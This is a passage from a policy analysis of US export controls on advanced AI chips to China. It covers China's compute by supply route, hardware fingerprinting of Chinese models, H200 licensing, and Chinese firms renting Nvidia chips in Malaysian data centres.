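| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 4.6 | about 1 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 (implied) | about 1.2 | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 32% |

The three estimates of the rented amount for 2026 are all between 1 and 1.2 million, so analysts agree much more closely about rentals than about the total, though they may share sources. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, gave the Institute for Progress's shares as a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027, which matches the table after rounding.

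These counts may already be out of date. Oracle cancelled its lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, according to ChinaTalk. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the region had spare capacity as operators stopped serving Chinese customers.

### Removing one route at a time

ChinaTalk's April estimate is old and probably too high on rentals, but it gives separate figures for each route, so it can be used to work out what each version of zero access would remove. The last column of this table gives the total that China would have had without that route.

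| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.38 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 2.39 million |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 1.82 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| All routes | 2.84 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

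Without any of the three American routes, China would have had 904,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the total. Rentals are the largest route on the central estimates, but the ranges overlap so much that smuggling could be the largest and rentals only half its size.

A government that adopted zero access today would achieve much less than this, because it could not recall the chips that Chinese firms have already bought or smuggled. Those firms could lose only the chips they rent, as contracts end or operators cut them off. Without the rented chips, China would have 1.82 million H100-equivalents, half of them American. Some of the rented chips in the estimate are in the United States, so a rule on foreign data centres would not end those rentals.

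On ChinaTalk's November figures for frontier training alone, ending rentals would remove 1.2 million of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents and leave 2.4 million.

Sales matter much more for the future than they have in the past. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without approving or rejecting them. The chips would have provided about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, more than twice all the American compute China had bought legally and about as much as it was renting.

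The Institute for Progress forecasts that American-designed chips will supply about 65 per cent of Chinese firms' 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or about 5.7 million. If all 2.8 million of the rented H100-equivalents are American, Chinese firms would hold another 2.9 million in American chips themselves. Chinese-designed chips would supply the remaining 3.1 million. Ending rentals would reduce the 2027 total to 6 million, which is still more than the 2026 total including rentals. To keep China near its present level, Washington would also have to stop the new sales and the smuggling.

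The computing power subtracted for each route is the most that closing it could remove, because Chinese firms can switch to other routes. A firm that lost its rented Blackwells might buy smuggled ones or pay more for Huawei's chips, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many Huawei chips it could get.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

Estimates of chip supplies do not show which chips Chinese developers used for their best models, and the developers often do not disclose this. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit by the platform where many developers publish their models, found no recoverable evidence of the hardware used for more than 40 per cent of those models. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit group Unemployment Labs, published a method for identifying the hardware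 from the models themselves.

The method relies on how software fills a model's parameters before training. It uses random-looking numbers from a generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. The chip splits this work among its processing units, so the number of units affects where in the model each value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. With 48 workers, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same values land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

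Hopper chips have 132 of these units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training then overwrites nearly all the starting values. A few survive, for example in the parameters for symbols that never occurred in the training text. DePue took these surviving values from published models and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that would reproduce them. He then tested the result on parameters he had kept out of the search.

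Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell layouts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ling-3.1-flash from the payments company Ant Group matched the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and the weakest of the six was 49 above. He also ran the software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 could not. The result was the reverse for the older DeepSeek-V3, where the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, according to iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tested the method on 24 models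 whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

DePue found that one other chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the same pattern if only 148 or 152 of its 304 units are switched on. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models, since a developer would have little reason to run an expensive chip with about half its units switched off. Even if a developer had done so, it would not change the policy question much, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

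The evidence shows which kind of chip created a model's starting values, but a developer could in principle create them on one machine and train on another. DePue and his colleagues wrote that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwell chips did the training, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Their estimate that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwells assumes that conclusion, and they are not confident in the estimate. If it is right, the chips were equivalent to 28,000 to 41,000 H100s, or 2 to 3 per cent of the computing power Chinese firms were renting. The figure leaves out the chips developers need for experiments and for serving users, so it doesn't measure their total use.

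The method also works only on models whose parameters are public. The latest such models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. A Hopper match does little to show whether a developer got its chips legally, because the H800, which Nvidia sold to China in 2023, leaves the same fingerprint as the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there.

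The published parameters also do not reveal where a chip was or who owned it, so they cannot be used to tell a rented Blackwell from a smuggled one. Other evidence points to more than one route to the chips. Smugglers brought DeepSeek's several thousand Blackwells into China, according to six people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s and using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. A limit on rentals could have stopped Moonshot from using the servers in Thailand, but would not have affected the smuggled chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in China.

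## Deciding which chips may be sold to China

BIS could refuse every licence to sell leading-edge chips to China, approve only chips that are some way behind the best, or let American companies sell whatever Chinese customers want.

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has allowed unrestricted sales of chips to China. Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there and never got it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The version under discussion in late 2025 was the B30A, which offers about half the performance of a B300 for half the price. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese laboratories could use it to match American training clusters for only 20 per cent more money. Since then, the debate has been about older chips and which chips count as old.

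### The H20 as a bargaining chip

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence even for the H20, because the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement was to last indefinitely, but in July officials assured Nvidia that they would approve its licence applications.

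Washington made the change for trade reasons. It had been lifting export controls in return for Chinese rare earth minerals, and Trump's negotiators had insisted that the H20 was not negotiable. But Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then described it as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, Bloomberg). In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue in China from the H20 and AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308. Trump called the H20 "an old chip that China already has" (S&P Global 2025).

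Some former officials objected to exchanging a security measure for trade concessions or revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. The objection is reasonable, because once Washington has traded away a control that it justified on military grounds, Beijing has a reason to seek a similar deal on the next one.

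John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, argued that Washington should compare the H20 with Chinese chips rather than American ones. He said it was old by American standards but much better than anything Huawei could make in quantity, especially in memory. He also cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, probably in a cluster large enough to meet the US definition of a supercomputer. He proposed keeping the limit just ahead of what Chinese factories can produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

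Moolenaar's limit would stop Chinese firms from getting chips far better than their own, but it would not restrict how many they bought. He estimated that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. With so few chips, China would gain from buying more, even if they were no better than its own.

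### The terms for the H200

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit within these limits. The B30A would not, because it would have half the B300's TPP, or about 27,000.

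Case-by-case review is available only if the exporter certifies several things:

- **Volume.** The total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale.
- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States, with no stake in the sale, must check samples from every shipment.
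- **Customers.** The buyer must not be a military user or on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items. It must also screen its own customers so that no such organisation can use the chips over a network.

If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do with theirs.

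The volume limit depends on American purchases rather than on China's needs or abilities, so a chip that sold well in the United States can also go to China in large numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the exports the policy would permit at 850,000 H200s. *BIS Reverses Course*, a summary of the CNAS work by the data-centre company Introl, reports that analysts expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of only 390,000 H200s in 2026.

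The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a Chinese company's application for a data centre elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip must enter the United States before it can go to China, and the government charges its 25 per cent at that point. The charge is a tariff under a separate presidential proclamation, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). American law forbids fees for export licence applications, and an import tariff avoids that ban.

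### Nearly 880,000 approvals

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to publish the licence applications, revealing how BIS had used this discretion. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The data cover December 2025 to May 2026. Mast had opposed H200 sales from the start, telling a supporter of the policy in January "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

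The figures for individual companies come from Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | about 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 |
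| Others | about 358,000 |
| Total | 879,868 |

If each chip counts as one H100, the approvals come to nearly twice the 460,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China had bought legally since 2020.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, and together they received 31 per cent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The January rule excludes military users and organisations on the Entity List, but being on the Pentagon's list does not disqualify a buyer, so BIS could approve these companies without breaking the rule. People who think China's army can draw on any large technology company will see this as a gap in the rule, but a policy meant to deny chips only to weapons laboratories would allow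 sales to Tencent.

### Few deliveries

Nvidia planned to start by shipping 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from its existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In January Beijing agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

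Sales picked up in the autumn, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The $2.4 billion cannot have paid for that stockpile, since that would mean a price of $4,000 a chip, about a third of the price of Nvidia's much weaker workstation cards. It is unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong.

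On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these sales, had left as chief executive the week before, and the administration had issued the remote access rule the previous day. Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips to China have therefore stopped, although the policy that permits them remains in force.

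### Beijing's reasons for holding back

Chinese officials worry about depending on American technology, but Chinese companies need more computing power than the country's factories can supply. As a compromise, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to CNA's summary of a report by The Information. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

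This division protects Chinese chipmakers. Their chips are weakest at training, so imported H200s take little training business from them, and they face less American competition in the growing market for inference. The division also made Beijing's limit much tighter than Washington's, since BIS had approved more than four times as many chips as Beijing seemed willing to let in.

By the time BIS released the new rule on 13 January, David Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting American strategy, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

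The Chinese government's caution made chips more expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which nobody can legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan.

### Whether sales add computing power or replace Chinese chips

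Trump said H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. On this view, a Chinese company that buys an H200 would otherwise have bought a Huawei processor, so the sale takes revenue from Huawei without giving China much more computing power. Huang had called the controls a "failure" that fuelled Huawei's rise. He said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to almost nothing, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

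The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. In December 2025, the institute estimated that Chinese factories would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. If Chinese buyers would take Huawei's whole output, H200s can only add to China's total computing power. The institute also calculated how much of the American lead would remain under different policies.

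| Policy | American computing power made in 2026, relative to China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 exports | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Exports of the B30A (Blackwell) | from 4 times to slightly less than China's |

The H200 range depends on how many chips Chinese companies would buy and how much American developers use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The lower end would require more sales than either government has allowed. Still, by this calculation, a chip from the previous generation can remove most of a lead if China gets enough of them. The institute estimates that training on H200s costs about 50 per cent more than training on Blackwells of the same total power, and the Chinese state could subsidise the difference.

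Even on Trump's assumption, sales on the scale that BIS approved would have added a lot to China's computing power in the short run, because H200s cannot replace more chips than Chinese factories make. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 chips in 2026 and none of the 390,000 Chinese equivalents had sold, China would still have gained about 490,000.

The displacement argument is stronger for later years. If Huawei lost customers to Nvidia, it might build fewer factories, which would leave China with less computing power in 2028. The Institute for Progress doubts this, because Beijing can require companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington permits. Huawei's gain in market share after 2022 fits Huang's account, but Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance and demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain the controls caused.

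The Select Committee has argued that sales could also take chips from American buyers. Moolenaar (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s available and would have to make any more for China with memory that American customers needed. The certificate about American supply that the rule requires from exporters is meant to prevent this, but exporters would find it difficult to give one honestly for newly made chips during a worldwide memory shortage.

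### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Huawei's sales records would be the most useful evidence. If Huawei sold everything it could make while H200s were arriving, the imports added to China's computing power. Unsold stock or price cuts would suggest that the imports replaced Huawei chips instead. Nvidia's withdrawal in November allows a second test. If the H200 had been taking customers from Huawei, Huawei should now sell more than it had planned, but if its factories were already at their limit, its sales should barely change. This test will be weak if Nvidia delivered too few chips to affect Huawei.

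Finding out whether imports slow China's factory building will take longer. Researchers could check whether Huawei and its suppliers cut their investment plans after December 2025, when Washington allowed sales, and raised them again after Nvidia stopped shipping.

The evidence so far favours the Institute for Progress's view. Prices for H200 servers have tripled, which probably would not have happened if Huawei's chips were a ready substitute, though Beijing's restrictions also pushed prices up. Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, a weaker product that needs no licence, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia expects to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027 and has told partners that they might get 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders exaggerate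 demand. But the Chinese companies want the cards mainly for inference, a market Beijing has tried to reserve for Chinese chips, so domestic supply seems to fall short even there.

### H200s at a military-linked university

Selling chips to civilian companies protects security only if the chips stay with those companies. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) from a local reseller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Reuters found the purchase in a procurement record on the university's website. The buyer was the university's management school, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*.

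Two chips for a management school pose no military threat. The university's five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies in 2026 matter more, because they let its departments use H200s and other Nvidia chips that it did not own. The January rule requires buyers of licensed H200s to prevent this kind of remote use by organisations on the Entity List.

Nobody has established where any of these chips came from or whether anyone broke American law. Nvidia had delivered no licensed H200s by May, so any the university was renting before then must have reached China some other way. Any it used in the autumn could have been licensed or smuggled. A ban on legal sales would not have kept smuggled chips from the university, but if the chips came from a licensed buyer, the conditions on the sale failed within months.

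The conditions depend heavily on companies that Washington cannot easily inspect. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration approved roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. One of them, New Matrix, was allowed to assemble the chips into computers, but recent checks found no clear sign of the company at its listed address. Its owners have ties to a private equity fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*. Mast's committee said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

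Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS replied that the certificates would be hard to verify, because a buyer can move chips elsewhere once they are in China. Nvidia says "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". That may be a good reason for the army to keep Nvidia chips out of its weapons, but it has evidently not deterred a university that buys two H200s and rents more.

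## Rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia

The US government cannot easily check where an H200 goes once it is in China, but a chip that a Chinese firm rents abroad stays with its foreign operator. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026, even for Blackwell chips, and Malaysia became the busiest rental market.

### Who owns the servers and who uses them

Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling. A cloud operator buys the servers, installs them there and sells computing time. A foreign subsidiary of the Chinese firm often signs the contract. Alibaba's Singapore unit, for instance, paid deposits and signed for Blackwell capacity through 2028, according to records of the cloud company Megaspeed described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

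This works only if the operator keeps ownership of the chips, because the headquarters rule applies to Chinese-owned buyers even in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that rents chips to ByteDance, says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

Some of the money comes from investors outside the AI industry. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi told The Wall Street Journal, in a 2025 report carried by Mint, that the manager had urged speed "before the rules tighten up".

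Chinese firms were already renting chips in Malaysia by July 2024, and the Trump administration kept that route open when it shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. A later Journal report, also in Mint, says the decision allowed these rentals, but the rule had never been enforced. It would have capped Malaysia's chip purchases, and Washington could have made a ban on Chinese users a condition of buying. Singapore operators did say Chinese firms wanted more capacity after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

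### Sixty hard drives

The Journal's 2025 report describes a rental by an unnamed Chinese AI developer. The developer first used the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using the chips, and the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

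Engineers in China then spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. In early March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. On an earlier trip they had packed all the drives together, but this time they divided them to avoid attracting Malaysian customs' attention.

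The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers carried them by hand because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, for example, the transfer would take about 74 days.

At the data centre the engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. If each server had the usual eight chips, the developer was using about 2,400. By June the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters, all of which could have fit on any one of their 60 drives.

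The trip did not appear to break any law, according to Asia Times's summary of the Journal's findings. Renting the servers required no American licence, so the Malaysian company served mainly to reduce scrutiny. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, described the method to Asia Times: "you can export your data to train your model. Then you import it back."

Larger firms divide the work in the same way. According to Financial Times reporting summarised by Tom's Hardware, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their Qwen and Doubao models at least partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They can then run the finished models in China on domestic chips. Private data cannot leave China, so any further training on Chinese users' data has to happen there.

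### ByteDance and Aolani

ByteDance planned a much larger rental in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would own and operate about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in 500 racks of 72 chips, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. That is roughly 82,000 H100-equivalents, and three times DePue's estimate of the number of Blackwells used for the five largest Chinese training runs he examined.

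Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani began leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in February 2025, and Nvidia gave it the top rank among its cloud partners. In March 2026 it had about $100 million of hardware, so the planned ByteDance cluster would have increased its equipment about 25-fold. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who would pay for the cluster. The Journal's later report put Aolani's hardware at about $2.5 billion at the beginning of the year, which probably includes the planned cluster.

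The servers were to come from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023, but Aivres kept buying American technology. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation in The Indian Express, reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of this technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and related equipment. The servers would have had a non-Chinese owner, but a Chinese company would have owned their supplier and another Chinese company would have used them.

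Nvidia said the arrangement was legal and raised no objection, and ByteDance is not on the Entity List. ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research outside China and to serve customers abroad, where it earns about a quarter of its revenue. It also has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. These are plausible reasons to want chips in Malaysia, but the American rules did not stop ByteDance from bringing the resulting models back to China.

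In autumn 2026 Aolani invited banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia. At the price reported in March, that would pay for about 7,000 B200s. The Singapore bank DBS was the lead arranger. Work on the loan stopped after Washington announced the remote access rule on 16 November. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, and some described the loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. The bankers did not yet know which companies would need licences or how officials would decide. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project in compliance with the rule.

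Some lenders also delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital and serves ByteDance from its Malaysian sites. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. These projects depend on borrowed money, so uncertainty about licences can delay them before officials refuse any.

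### The Johor sites

Most of the large rental capacity is in Johor, across the water from Singapore. Epoch AI tracks large data centres around the world, and according to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute it tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to the Singapore company DayOne, and the third is a Bridge Data Centres site called MY06. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. Smaller rentals, like the one with the hard drives, would probably not appear in this count.

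Bridge and ByteDance opened the MY06 site on 21 October 2022, according to Bridge Data Centres' *Bridge Data Centres and Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022). The first chip controls had come only two weeks earlier, so the partners must have planned the site before the controls took effect. Access to banned chips therefore cannot have been the original reason for building there, though it later became a reason for expanding.

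Nusajaya is the largest of the three. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that the campus held 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. If Chinese firms use all of it, the campus provides about half of the compute they rent. Epoch AI estimates that it contains H100s and B300s but lists their owner as unknown.

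DayOne may not own any of the chips. *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install their own servers. Customers sign contracts for 10 to 15 years and pay for the capacity whether they use it or not. Nvidia launched the B300 after the headquarters rule took effect, so ByteDance could not lawfully have bought those chips for Malaysia without a licence. The owner is presumably a non-Chinese company that leases them to ByteDance.

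DayOne began as the international arm of GDS. When it applied to list its shares in New York in October 2026, it disclosed that Malaysia had provided 87 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year. One company with "a leading short-form video platform" accounted for 69.2 per cent of the total, and two customers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. DoNews reported that The Information had identified the largest customer as ByteDance. ByteDance has booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses.

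These disclosures show that ByteDance is the main tenant, but not how much of the hardware trains AI models. A video platform also needs many chips to recommend videos. Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer, at about 15 per cent of revenue, so some of the chips in Johor may belong to an American company. The Epoch AI figure for Nusajaya is therefore better read as an upper limit on what Chinese developers can use there.

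### Applications to own chips abroad

ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to own chips in the region, through the applications ChinaTalk reported for 1.12 million H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The chips would have provided almost twice as much compute as Nusajaya. If they used as much power per unit of compute as Nusajaya's first two buildings, they would have needed about 1.6 gigawatts, more than all of DayOne's bookings in Johor.

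BIS returned these applications without action, although it approved H200s for ByteDance to own and use in China, where American officials can inspect very little, whereas in Malaysia they can at least visit. ByteDance could also rent the more powerful B200s in Malaysia without asking BIS. American policy in early 2026 was therefore hard to defend, whether the aim was zero Chinese access, which would have required closing all three routes, or supervised access, which would have favored the two in Malaysia.

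### What Malaysia wants and what it knows

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2 per cent, of the investment the government approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the country, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each provided about RM38 billion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

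Industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Losing those customers would hurt Malaysia's economy, though perhaps less than the size of the data-centre boom suggests. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy was growing by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

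Malaysia's first measure dealt with smuggling. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it. The permit does not restrict Chinese firms that use the chips inside Malaysia. Importing the chips required no licence, and data centres did not have to tell the government who their users were.

The government began to change this in November 2026. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He later limited the GPU disclosure to chips under American export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities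 on 24 November, the trade ministry ordered that data-centre operators be told not to serve them.

In late November the ministry still had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, found this understandable. Operators had never had to report this information, and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

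Malaysian ministers say that operators must follow American rules if they want American chips, but they do not want to turn Chinese business away. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept American conditions on where US companies export the chips they make in the country. It would refuse any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*. Anwar was talking about factories, so his remarks don't show how far Malaysia would go to keep Chinese tenants in its data centres.

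### Renting instead of selling

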